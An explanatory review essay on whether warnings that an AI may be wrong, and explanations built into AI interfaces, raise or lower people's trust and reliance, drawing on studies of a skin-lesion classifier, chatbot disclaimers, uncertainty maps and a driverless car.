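# Do warnings that an AI is unreliable raise trust when they are built into its explanations?

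## The question and the terms it depends on

Many AI systems now present an output with an explanation and a warning that the output may be wrong. The explanation is meant to show people what the output is based on, and the warning is meant to keep them from relying on it too much. Researchers want to know whether these warnings raise, lower or don't affect the trust people report, and whether they change what people do.

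A screen for judging moles makes the question concrete. *SkinSplain* (Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues, 2025) describes a web interface for an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, in this case melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and nevus (an ordinary mole). Ventura, Katzke and colleagues later showed a static version of the screen to members of the public for *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), where XAI is short for explainable AI. The viewer sees a close-up photograph of the mole, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, and a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to that score. The screen also shows a reliability score, which drops when the photograph is unlike those the classifier learned from.

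Suppose a designer adds the line "This system can make mistakes" at the bottom. Someone worried about a mole reads a melanoma score of 12, looks at the heat map and then reads the warning. That person should now trust the score less if the classifier often misses melanomas. But if it rarely misses them and the person was already inclined to ignore the score, a further drop in trust is a loss.

The added line is an unreliability warning, which is any message telling the user that the system can be wrong or that it may be wrong in the case at hand. A low reliability score is a warning about a single photograph. Ventura and colleagues give the example of a melanoma score of 98 next to a reliability score of 11, which is a near-certain answer about a kind of picture largely unfamiliar to the classifier.

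### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the attitude of being willing to depend on a system despite the risk that it fails. This definition draws on two older ones. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work on AI starts from, defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The management scholar Roger Mayer and two colleagues had earlier defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party.

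Both definitions include vulnerability. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, use it to distinguish trust from confidence, since a person with little to lose from an error may be confident in a system without trusting it. Someone who rates photographs of strangers' moles in an online survey risks very little, so they may be reporting confidence rather than trust.

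Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system, such as accuracy, that would justify trusting it. Katzke and colleagues report that their classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.95 on pictures it had not seen before. This means that, given one melanoma and one ordinary mole picked at random, it gives the melanoma the higher score about 95% of the time. A warning doesn't change that figure, and the figure doesn't determine how much people trust the classifier. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* that people often trust an untrustworthy model, and that even the most trustworthy model will not be trusted by everyone.

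A single figure also hides variation from picture to picture. Katzke and colleagues recount that ink from a surgical marker can change how an AI classifies a skin lesion, because traces of doctors' work tended to appear with high-risk lesions in the training pictures. The same classifier can therefore be trustworthy for clean photographs and much less so for inked ones.

Reliance is the behaviour of following or using a system's output, whatever the person says about trust. Suppose two nurses use the same classifier to screen skin lesions. One distrusts it but relies on it completely, because she has a full waiting room and no time to examine each mole. She refers every patient with a high score and sends the others home. Her colleague trusts the classifier but relies on it little. He would have to answer for a missed cancer, so he examines every mole himself and acts on what he finds. He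 would rank above her on a questionnaire about trust, but below her on a record of who acted on the score alone.

Lee and See explain such cases with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so workload, self-confidence, effort and lack of time can all affect whether trust leads to reliance. In their example, which is the opposite of the hurried nurse's case, operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

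Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See open with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk. The older literature calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", terms that go back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*.

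Both terms depend on whether the output was correct, which the user often cannot know at the time. A person who always follows a classifier that is right 95 times in 100 will over-rely on it in the other five cases, but always following it may still be a sensible choice.

Some philosophers would not speak of trusting a classifier. Annette Baier used "reliance" for the attitude people have towards inanimate things, such as a stool they expect to hold their weight. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, keep the word "trust" for AI because people attribute intent to AI systems but not to stools. Most research on AI does the same, and reserves "reliance" for people's behaviour.

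### What an explanation interface shows

An explanation interface is the part of a screen that shows why a system gave its output or what is happening inside it. Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation User Interfaces*, trace the idea to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which divided explainable AI into two stages, producing an explanation and presenting it to a person. An interface can present the same computed explanation as a picture, a number or a paragraph. An explanation can cover a single output or how the whole model works.

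Four forms recur in the research:

- Feature highlights mark the parts of the input that weighed most on the output, such as pixels in a photograph or words in a sentence.
- Counterfactuals show a small change to the input that would have led to a different output, so that a rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have meant approval.
- Written reasons put the explanation into sentences, which a language model can produce along with its answer.
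- Displays of internal state show readings taken from inside the model.

One example of a display of internal state is the dashboard that Chen, Wu and colleagues built in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). It shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, extracted from inside an open-source language model. The estimates appear next to the chat in real time, and the user can alter them. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes a visualization for people who are designing their own chatbot and want to anticipate how it will behave. The display in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) covers a whole conversation, during which a model's behaviour can drift.

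Explanations and warnings usually supply different kinds of information. Lee and See distinguish what an automatic system does (its performance) from how it does it (its process). A heat map is about process, and "This system can make mistakes" is about performance. But an explanation can also serve as a warning. If the heat map lights up over an ink mark beside the mole, a viewer who knows that ink is irrelevant has a reason to doubt the score. Visser and colleagues observe that explanations can help people identify correct outputs and expose false ones, and that research on explainable AI has emphasized the first use over the second.

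### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is high where the system performs well and low where it performs badly. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) expresses the core of this idea by comparing the system's actual trustworthiness, *W*, with the trustworthiness a person believes it has, *T*. Trust is appropriate when *T* = *W*. The person over-trusts the system when *T* is greater than *W* and under-trusts it when *T* is smaller.

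The comparison is simple for a system that performs equally well on every input, but harder for the skin classifier, whose accuracy varies. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of 100 photographs are clean and the classifier is right about 76 of them, or 95%. The other 20 have ink marks, and it is right about 10 of those, or 50%. Its overall accuracy is 86%. A user who expects 86% accuracy on every photograph matches the average, but under-trusts the classifier by 9 points on clean photographs and over-trusts it by 36 points on inked ones.

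Lee and See use "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability, "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for how closely trust follows particular functions of the system or moment-to-moment changes in its capability. The user who expects 86% everywhere has good calibration in their narrow sense but no resolution. The kind of calibrated trust that matters for warnings requires all three.

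Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A patient might trust a good classifier because the screen shows a hospital's logo. The level of trust is then right, but it isn't warranted, because the patient would have trusted a bad classifier with the same logo just as much.

Benk and Sokol (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Comparing trust with trustworthiness requires knowing which outputs were correct. For a mole, a laboratory can examine the tissue. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm coming, who asks an AI tool which path to take. The length of each path can be measured, but nobody can say beforehand which one will end without an injury. They add that an AI system may change the user's goals, and with them the standard for judging its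 advice. They do not reject calibration for well-defined problems, and the skin-lesion screen is close to such a problem. Much of the advice people now seek from chatbots concerns problems that are not well defined, so findings about calibrated trust may not apply to it.

### When a rise in trust is a good thing

If a warning raises trust, the rise is good when people trust the system less than it deserves and bad when they already trust it too much. Lee and See make this point as advice to designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

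| | Trust rises | Trust falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Good system, which deserves more trust than it gets** | Good: people accept help that they were turning down | Bad: under-reliance grows more likely |
| **Bad system, which deserves less trust than it gets** | Bad: over-reliance grows more likely | Good: people are readier to catch its errors |

Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, stress that both too much trust and too little do harm. Too much exposes people to injuries they could have avoided, while too little deprives them of a system that works, which in medicine can also be harmful.

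"Good" and "bad" in the table are relative to the trust that people start with. A classifier that is right 95 times in 100 belongs in the lower row if its users think it is never wrong. Trust can also move in the right direction but go too far. If a system is right 85% of the time and a warning lowers a user's expectation from 95% to 70%, the gap between expected and actual accuracy grows from 10 points to 15.

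Even a fall in trust of the right size is a crude remedy. Visser and colleagues note that a lower willingness to rely makes over-reliance less likely but also reduces reliance where the system is right. Users need a way to recognise when they should not follow the system. Suppose a warning about ink marks gave the user in the invented example this ability, raising the accuracy they expected to 95% for the clean photographs and lowering it to 50% for the inked ones. The average over all 100 would still be 86%. Anyone who asked only whether trust had gone up or down would conclude that the warning had done nothing, even though the user could now tell when the system was more likely to be wrong.

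Three questions follow for the skin-lesion screen and others like it. First, how do warnings affect trust and reliance, and does the effect depend on what the warnings contain? Second, what do explanations do without a warning? An explanation may raise trust while a warning lowers it, and a study that adds both at once cannot tell the two effects apart. Third, what do the studies measure? Many ask for a single overall rating of trust. Others, as Benk and Sokol observe, count how often people follow the AI's advice and use that count as a measure of both trust and reliance, which would classify the hurried nurse as trusting the AI.

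## Why a warning might raise trust, lower it or do nothing

One can reasonably argue that the line "This system can make mistakes" will raise trust in the skin classifier, lower it or do nothing. These arguments conflict partly because they concern different grounds for trust. Roger Mayer and his colleagues listed three: ability (competence at the task), integrity (honesty and keeping to principles) and benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts). Ability applies easily to a classifier. Integrity fits a program less well, but people can judge the honesty of the company that made it, and researchers have even asked people to rate the honesty of maps.

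### Admitting faults as a sign of honesty

A company wants its product to look good, so it has a reason to leave out a warning that its AI makes mistakes. If it includes the warning anyway, readers may conclude that it puts the truth ahead of sales, which gives them another reason to trust its system. Trust should therefore rise if the warning improves readers' view of the company's honesty more than it lowers their view of the system's ability. Advertisers use the same reasoning when they mention a product's drawback along with its merits, which persuasion researchers call a two-sided message.

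A general warning is weak evidence that a company is honest. It counts as evidence only if honest companies print such warnings more often than dishonest ones do. Many AI products carry the same general caution, and even a dishonest company might include it to protect itself when an answer does harm. A statement that the classifier misses half the melanomas on inked photographs would be better evidence of honesty, since few companies would volunteer it unless they cared about the truth.

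One way to test the inference is to ask people about honesty and accuracy separately. In *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps*, Srivastava, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this for maps that show a statistic by area, such as binge drinking by American state. They recruited 161 people in the United States. One group of 82 saw six maps with a sharp-edged circle over each state, larger for higher values. The other 79 saw maps of the same six statistics with fuzzy circles, which were fuzzier where the figure was less certain. The researchers made up the uncertainty levels, giving about 70% of the states on each map the same level (low, moderate or high). After each map, participants rated how well each of 12 adjectives described it, from 1 to 7, and the average was the trust score.

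The fuzzy maps received lower scores. The odds of a higher score were about 63% lower for people who saw uncertainty than for people who didn't (odds ratio 0.372). If a sharp map had a 50% chance of scoring 6 or more, the same map with fuzzy circles would have about a 27% chance.

Srivastava and colleagues also proposed a hypothesis very close to the honesty argument, that admitting a little uncertainty would earn more trust than admitting none. They found no evidence for it. Maps with mostly low uncertainty scored slightly lower for trust than the sharp maps, and the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.614, p = 0.24). The researchers call low uncertainty "trust-neutral", which may be too strong, because an estimate this imprecise is also compatible with a real loss of trust.

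The ratings of individual adjectives bear more directly on honesty. With the fuzzy circles, ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" fell the most, while those for "fair" and "honest" did not change significantly. People did not see the mapmaker as more honest, which counts against the inference, though not decisively. The comparison group saw sharp maps that already noted that the data came from samples and named a source, such as the Census Bureau. This mild admission from a reputable body may have left little room for honesty ratings to rise.

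Srivastava and colleagues review some earlier studies of public forecasts that had more favorable results for admitting uncertainty. Joslyn and colleagues found that weather maps showing a range of likely values kept people's trust as well as maps showing a single value, as measured by whether people said they would use the same type of forecast again. Padilla and colleagues asked people directly how much they trusted maps of COVID-19 forecasts. Trust rose as the maps displayed more forecasts, then levelled off and fell as the display grew more complex. Extra forecasts show disagreement but also add information, so the rise in trust may have had nothing to do with honesty about uncertainty.

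### Errors that come with an excuse

A warning might also protect trust later, when the system makes a mistake, as any imperfect system eventually will. A user who thought it nearly perfect may take the first failure as proof that it is useless, and trust it less than its record deserves. If the warning explained why the system fails, the user can instead put the mistake down to a particular difficulty, such as ink on the skin, and keep their opinion of how it handles other photographs. After an error, trust should therefore be higher among people who received the warning, and this could happen even if the warning lowered their trust at first.

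Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tested the idea by asking students at Cameron University to decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army post. A simulated aid, described in the instructions as a "contrast detector", gave its own verdict. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review written for DARPA's programme on explainable AI, report a total of 219 students in three experiments, with 200 slides to judge. In the second experiment, the aid made either half or twice as many errors as participants had made in the first, and a bar graph could show the running error rates of both student and aid. In the third, students saw the aid's cumulative record after the first 100 slides.

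The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, even though they were told in the instructions that it was not always accurate. After they watched it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids and depended more on their own judgement. But students who were told why the aid might err, for example because the shading from a tree can look like a human form, trusted and relied on it more.

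This finding directly supports the prediction, for behaviour as well as attitudes. It also suggests that merely admitting fallibility is not enough, since students lost faith in the aid even after being told it was not always accurate. Perhaps they needed to know why it might make a particular mistake.

However, this argument supports adding warnings only if people lose too much trust after an error, which is doubtful. They may well do so when the aid makes half as many errors as they do. But Dzindolet and colleagues report that knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted. Explaining why an aid errs does not make its errors rarer. Someone whose aid errs twice as often as they do is right to lose trust in it, and the remark about trees makes them slower to learn this. In principle, the remark could help a careful student, who might ignore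 the aid on slides with dark trees and follow it elsewhere, but a general rise in reliance is not evidence that students did so.

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied a similar effect but started from users' disappointment. They drew on the expectation confirmation model, which holds that satisfaction depends on the difference between what a person expected and what they got. Their test system imitated an e-mail inbox with a Scheduling Assistant that highlighted sentences asking for a meeting. People in a pretest expected it to work about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to disappoint most users.

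The researchers tried three ways of preparing people before they used the assistant: an indicator of the accuracy to expect, a set of examples showing how the assistant recognised requests, and a control for changing how readily the assistant highlighted a sentence. Under the model, the indicator is meant to reduce the shortfall between expected and actual accuracy. If the assistant is 50% accurate, a person who expects 75% is 25 points short, and lowering that expectation to 50% removes the shortfall.

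Kocielnik and colleagues ran two studies, with 150 and 400 participants, using two equally accurate versions of the assistant. One rarely highlighted sentences that weren't meeting requests, but it missed more of the real ones. The other missed few requests but highlighted more sentences by mistake. People accepted the second version more readily. The researchers suggest that this is because its errors are easier to fix. A user can ignore a needless highlight, but has to enter the time and date of a missed meeting by hand. Preparation significantly increased satisfaction and acceptance for the version that missed more requests, which fits the argument because that version gave users more cause for annoyance.

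It is harder to tell whether the assistant deserved the extra acceptance. Acceptance and satisfaction are different from trust, and a user could accept the assistant for good or bad reasons. One user might value the highlights it gets right and still read every message, while another might stop checking unmarked messages and miss a meeting.

If satisfaction depends on how far a system falls short of expectations, as the model assumes, a designer can raise satisfaction by making the system sound worse than it is. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that earlier marketing studies manipulated expectations by deception, for instance by distorting product descriptions. They chose honest methods instead, partly for ethical reasons and partly because people who keep using a system will discover how well it performs.

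### A warning as bad news

People who learn from a warning that an AI fails more often than they thought have a reason to trust it less, so their trust should fall. They don't have to be irrational or dislike AI for this to happen.

Its weakest premise is that the warning tells people the system is worse than they thought. Whether it does depends on what they believed beforehand and on which systems they think carry warnings. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user sees an 80% chance that the skin classifier is a good one, which is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is a poor one, which is right 70% of the time. The accuracy they expect is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%. Suppose they also believe that every poor classifier carries a warning but only half of the good ones do. Once they have seen a warning, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this classifier is a good one:

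(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.67

The accuracy they expect drops to about 87%. But the warning's effect depends on the user's other beliefs. If they believe that all classifiers carry the warning, the probability stays at 0.8 and the expected accuracy at 90%. If they believe that only the makers of good classifiers test them carefully enough to add one, the expected accuracy rises to 95%.

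A warning that includes a figure leaves users less to guess, but its effect still depends on what they expected. "Accurate 90% of the time" would disappoint someone who assumed that the classifier was never wrong but reassure someone who expected 75%, the figure from Kocielnik and colleagues' pretest.

When a message does contain bad news, people seem to respond to how bad it is. Among participants who saw fuzzy circles in the study by Srivastava and colleagues, the odds of a higher trust score were about 53% lower for maps with mostly moderate uncertainty, and about 68% lower for maps with mostly high uncertainty, than for maps with mostly low uncertainty. Scores for the words about accuracy also fell furthest, which fits the argument that the lost trust is trust in competence. Figures from small or variable samples do deserve less trust, so these readers were responding sensibly to the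 legend.

### A warning as no news

If every system carries the same warning, the calculation above leaves expected accuracy unchanged. The warning then has no effect because users already expect errors. A warning can also have no effect because users no longer read it. People who have seen the same grey line under hundreds of chatbot answers may not notice it under the next one.

A warning would leave trust ratings unchanged if users already had a fair idea of the AI's error rate, or if they had stopped reading the warning. The first group doesn't need the warning, but the second may still believe, for example, that a classifier never misses a melanoma, and needs a warning that gets noticed.

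Users who already expect errors may still learn something from a warning, because "it sometimes fails" is a very vague belief. People in Kocielnik and colleagues' pretest expected errors about a quarter of the time, but the assistant they were going to use failed half the time. Students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments were told that the aid was not always accurate, yet they still began by thinking it reliable. People who use chatbots in 2026 have probably seen more AI errors than either group had, so a general caution is likely to tell them less. But knowing that AI makes errors doesn't tell them whether ink on the skin affects a melanoma score. The argument that warnings tell users nothing new is therefore strongest against a blanket disclaimer and weaker against a message about particular conditions or a particular output.

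But even a message about a particular decision can leave trust unchanged. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Cumbal and colleagues on delivery robots that displayed how confident they were. The display made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures, and participants disagreed about whether it was useful. Luo and colleagues suspect that the low stakes explain this, since a misjudgement by a delivery robot is less dangerous than one by a car.

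### What people say about admitted uncertainty and how they rate it

In Luo and colleagues' virtual reality experiment, 26 people aged 18 to 34 had to cross a dark two-lane street with no traffic lights. A driverless car approached from the right, braked and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road to show that it was giving way. In two of the four conditions, a screen on the front of the car read "Pedestrian Detected" and gave a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car had no such screen and showed its uncertainty by braking unevenly, more erratically when confidence was low. The car stopped every time, but nobody told the participants beforehand that it would.

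In interviews afterwards, 12 participants said they would trust a car more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less. Another four said their trust would rise only if the displayed confidence was high. Their reasons match two of the arguments above. One participant (P20) said that the communication suggested the system was honest. Two of the eight who would trust the car less doubted that an autonomous vehicle should make mistakes at all, so they saw any confidence below 100% as a flaw.

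After each crossing, participants rated the car they had just met on a standard trust scale. They gave higher ratings when the car's confidence was high than when it was low (F(1, 25) = 11.00, p = .003), and this difference accounted for about 31% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other effects in the analysis. These ratings were about one car and the confidence it had just expressed, whereas the interview question was about cars that admit uncertainty as a general practice.

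A person can, without contradiction, approve of cars admitting their uncertainty and still distrust a car that reports 20%. P20 called the communication honest and said that the text increased trust, but that a percentage like 20% raised doubts about the vehicle's actions. Asking P20 only whether cars should admit their uncertainty would have revealed the approval but not the doubts. For the same reason, people who say they would trust a more candid skin classifier may still rate it lower when a poor reliability score appears beside their own mole.

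Ratings were also higher for the percentage than for the uneven braking (F(1, 25) = 13.90, p = .001), and Luo and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty explicitly led to higher trust. This supports the honesty argument less than it seems to, because every car in the experiment signalled uncertainty in some way, so nobody rated one that hid it. The cars with the screen also slowed down smoothly, while the others braked, sped up and braked again, which some participants took for a system error. People may simply have preferred the smoother car, or liked seeing the words "Pedestrian Detected".

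Some participants also misunderstood the percentage. Four took it for the battery level, and one thought at first that the display was an advertisement. They had seen the figure but could hardly have learned anything from it about the car's judgement. A warning can therefore also do nothing because people misunderstand it, in addition to the two reasons in the no-news argument.

It is also hard to tell whether the fall in trust at 20% confidence was good calibration. More caution was reasonable given the figure on the screen. But the car stopped just as it did at 90%, and the researchers had chosen both figures for contrast instead of taking them from a working system. The lower ratings matched the displayed confidence, not a difference in how well the car performed.

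### Opposite movements in ability and integrity

The four arguments are easier to tell apart when people rate a system's ability and integrity separately, which some trust questionnaires allow.

| Argument | Rating of ability | Rating of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| **Honesty** | Little change | Rises |
| **Excused errors** | After an error, higher than it would be without the warning | No clear prediction |
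| **Bad news** | Falls | Little change |
| **No news** | No change | No change |

The map results fit the row for bad news, since ratings on the words for accuracy fell and ratings on "honest" did not change significantly. To test the prediction for excused errors, researchers would need to collect ratings after people have seen the system fail, rather than straight after they read the warning.

More than one argument can be right about the same warning. P20's remarks suggest a gain in integrity and a loss in ability, which a total score would combine. Of the 12 adjectives that Srivastava and colleagues used, five are about accuracy and seven, including "fair" and "honest", are about dependability and reliability. Suppose that a warning lowered each of the five by 0.7 points and raised each of the seven by 0.5. The losses and gains would both total 3.5 points, so the average would not change,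 and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the warning told people nothing new. On a questionnaire with five adjectives of each kind, the same reactions would lower the average by 0.1, and the warning would appear to have lowered trust slightly.

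## Kinds of warning and what each has done

How much people can learn from a warning depends on whether it stays the same for every output or changes from one output to the next.

| Kind of warning | Example for the skin classifier | Changes with the output? |
|---|---|---|
| **Blanket disclaimer** | "This system can make mistakes" | No |
| **Stated accuracy** | "This system is wrong about 14% of photographs" | No |
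| **Limitation disclosure** | "This system is unreliable when there is ink on the skin" | No |
| **Verbal uncertainty** | "I'm not sure, but this looks like an ordinary mole" | Yes |
| **Score or highlight** | A reliability score of 11 beside the melanoma score | Yes |
| **Several differing outputs** | Verdicts from ten versions of the classifier, three of which disagree with the rest | Yes |

The last three are all forms of case-level warning, since each concerns a single output.

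### What a warning gains by picking out cases

To see why the right-hand column matters, suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user working alone would be right in 70. If she follows the system every time, she gets 80 right.

A blanket disclaimer makes her warier, so she sets the system's answer aside in 30 cases and decides those herself. The disclaimer gives her no clue about which cases to choose, so she picks them at random. The system is right in 80% of the 70 cases where she still follows it, and she is right in 70% of the other 30:

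(70 × 0.8) + (30 × 0.7) = 56 + 21 = 77

Now suppose that she gets a case-level warning instead. It marks 30 cases, and the system is wrong in 15 of them. The system makes 20 errors in all, so only five remain among the 70 unmarked cases. She follows it on those and decides the marked ones herself:

(70 − 5) + (30 × 0.7) = 65 + 21 = 86

She follows the system 70% of the time with either warning, so a researcher who measured only reliance would see no difference between them. But compared with always following the system, she gets three fewer cases right with the disclaimer and six more right with the case-level warning.

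Her total would be 86 only if she were as accurate on the marked cases as on the rest. She may be less accurate on them, because blurred photographs are hard for people as well as for classifiers. The system is right in half of the marked cases, so deciding them herself helps only if she gets more than half right. If she got exactly half right, her total would fall back to 80.

The figure of 77 also rests on the assumption that she overrules the system at random. If the disclaimer made her look harder at every answer, she might overrule mainly the wrong ones, even without marks to guide her. Whether people do this is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on how easy the errors are to spot.

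### Blanket disclaimers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how a disclaimer affected reliance and accuracy. Each of 400 online workers in the United States answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers prepared the advice beforehand, and on the logic questions it was wrong half the time. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the person's full context. Everyone, including the group with no warning, saw reasons for the advice, so the experiment isolates the effect of the disclaimer but does not show its effect without an explanation.

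When people's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, those without a warning switched to the advice 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. With the disclaimer, they switched to right advice 71% of the time and to wrong advice 44% of the time. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). People who saw the disclaimer seem to have read the advice more critically and caught some of its errors, rather than overruling the model at random like the user in the invented example.

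However, this result could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues tested that ratio 12 times, for three interventions and several ways of defining reliance, and this was the only significant improvement. On the jars, the disclaimer made people less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright (21%, against 32% without it), but fewer people adopted good estimates too (39% against 47%, a difference that was not significant). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. The researchers did not use a trust questionnaire, but they asked people for their opinions of the advice. Those who saw the disclaimer found the advice less helpful, though not significantly less accurate.

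In a task with more obvious errors, a blanket disclaimer had a clearer effect at first and then a weaker one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. The diagnosis depended on whether a pictured tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples "positive" or "negative". It was right about 50 and wrong about the ten in which 60% of the cells were dark. People then classified 25 more samples without the AI. Anyone who still misjudged the 60/40 samples had probably adopted the AI's bias.

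In a study by Vicente and Matute, everyone in the AI groups read that AI systems can help to reduce human error, and the warned groups also read that AI is not infallible and can be biased. Vicente and Matute ran this comparison with 198 people, then repeated it with 243 and added a group that received no AI advice.

| Group | Errors on 60/40 samples with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
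| **198 people: no warning** | about 30% | about 28% |
| **198 people: warning** | 17% | about 14% |
| **243 people: no warning** | 35% | 24% |
| **243 people: warning** | 32% | 15% |
| **243 people: no AI advice** | 4% | 6% |

In the smaller experiment, the warned group made significantly fewer errors overall (p = .005). In the larger one, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the unwarned group then differed significantly from people who had worked without AI, and the warned group no longer did. But the direct test of this is to compare warned with unwarned people, and that difference was not significant. The warned group did again make fewer errors, so the warning may well have had some lasting benefit.

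The task also suited a blanket disclaimer. People working alone misjudged only 4% of the 60/40 samples, so anyone who looked at the cells could see that the AI was wrong. Participants also lost nothing by ignoring the AI's good advice, because they hardly needed it. Someone judging a mole has neither advantage. Even so, warned people in the larger experiment accepted the AI's wrong label on nearly a third of these samples.

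At the end, participants rated their trust in AI for healthcare from 1 to 9. In the larger experiment, AI users who had been warned averaged 6.24, and those who had not averaged 6.31. The question was about medical AI in general, so it could have missed a loss of trust in this particular system. Still, the ratings were related to what people had done, since those who had followed more of the bad advice tended to report more trust (r = .42).

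In an online experiment in Germany in October 2023, 508 adults read a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI correctly answered a user's questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of the readers first saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might be poor. The main outcome was trust, measured by all the readers' ratings of the chatbot's expertise, integrity and benevolence. Ratings were roughly 0.14 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer, but the difference was not significant (p = .11). The disclaimer also had no significant effect on how credible readers found the information. The sample gave the experiment a better than 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so the disclaimer is unlikely to have caused a large loss of trust, but it may have caused a small one.

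More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the chatbot's data sources, which fits the argument that people don't read disclaimers. The disclaimer still had no significant effect when the researchers repeated the analysis without these people. Participants who had understood the disclaimer may already have believed what it said. People's general feelings about chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did. The experiment gives no evidence about reliance, because nobody had to act on the chatbot's answers.

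Blanket disclaimers therefore have some effect on what people do, though not consistently, and little measurable effect on the trust people report. All of this evidence comes from short sessions. Half of the participants in the study by Bo and colleagues finished in under ten minutes, and the researchers doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working for long. They mention alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are often unfounded.

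### Stated accuracy

A stated accuracy is a blanket warning that includes a number. It can correct a user's idea of how often the system fails, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Vicente and Matute tested such a figure on 175 university students, using the same tissue task but with the AI's errors on samples that were 40% dark. One group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded up. On the samples that the AI always got wrong, the students' error rate with the AI on was 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the uninformed group.

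The two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the statistics don't support Vicente and Matute's advice to state the errors rather than the successes, although the order of the three groups fits it. The only significant difference between groups was that the "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI phase (p = .022). By then, the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more, while the "20% wrong" group stayed as cautious as before.

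Earlier findings on wording are also mixed. According to Vicente and Matute, Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that people used a diagnostic aid differently when its reliability was described as 80% correct rather than 20% incorrect. Kim and Song found no such difference in studies from 2020 and 2023. They used the Desert Survival Problem, in which people decide which items would be most useful to someone stranded in a desert. Compared with giving no figure, both "80% accuracy" and "a 20% error rate" lowered trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations. This fits the bad-news argument if people expect an AI to be right more than 80% of the time.

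After the task, Vicente and Matute also asked the students how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read no figure guessed 22.3% on average, closer to the truth than the "20% wrong" group (27.3%) or the "80% correct" group (35%). Yet the students given no figure had followed the most bad advice. They knew roughly how often the AI erred but had not applied this to individual samples, so in Lee and See's terms their trust was fairly well calibrated but lacked resolution. Since the figure didn't make students' estimates more accurate, it seems to have helped by making them more careful.

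### Limitation disclosures

A limitation disclosure describes how or when the system fails. It can help as much as a case-level warning if users can recognise those conditions themselves. If the 30 doubtful cases in the invented example were all photographs with visible ink marks, one sentence about ink could take the user from 77 to 86. But if the classifier fails on photographs unlike its training pictures, a user who has never seen those pictures cannot tell which cases to doubt, and the disclosure is no more useful than a blanket disclaimer.

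Few experiments have tested limitation disclosures alone, and their results differ. In the 2003 study with camouflaged soldiers, students who learned why the aid might err relied on it more, whether or not that reliance was warranted. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Vered and colleagues (2023) that told people about an AI's limitations and likely sources of error, and that they could contradict its advice, but people still followed its incorrect recommendations. By contrast, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites work by Metzger and colleagues in which written disclaimers about the limitations of language models reduced excessive trust.

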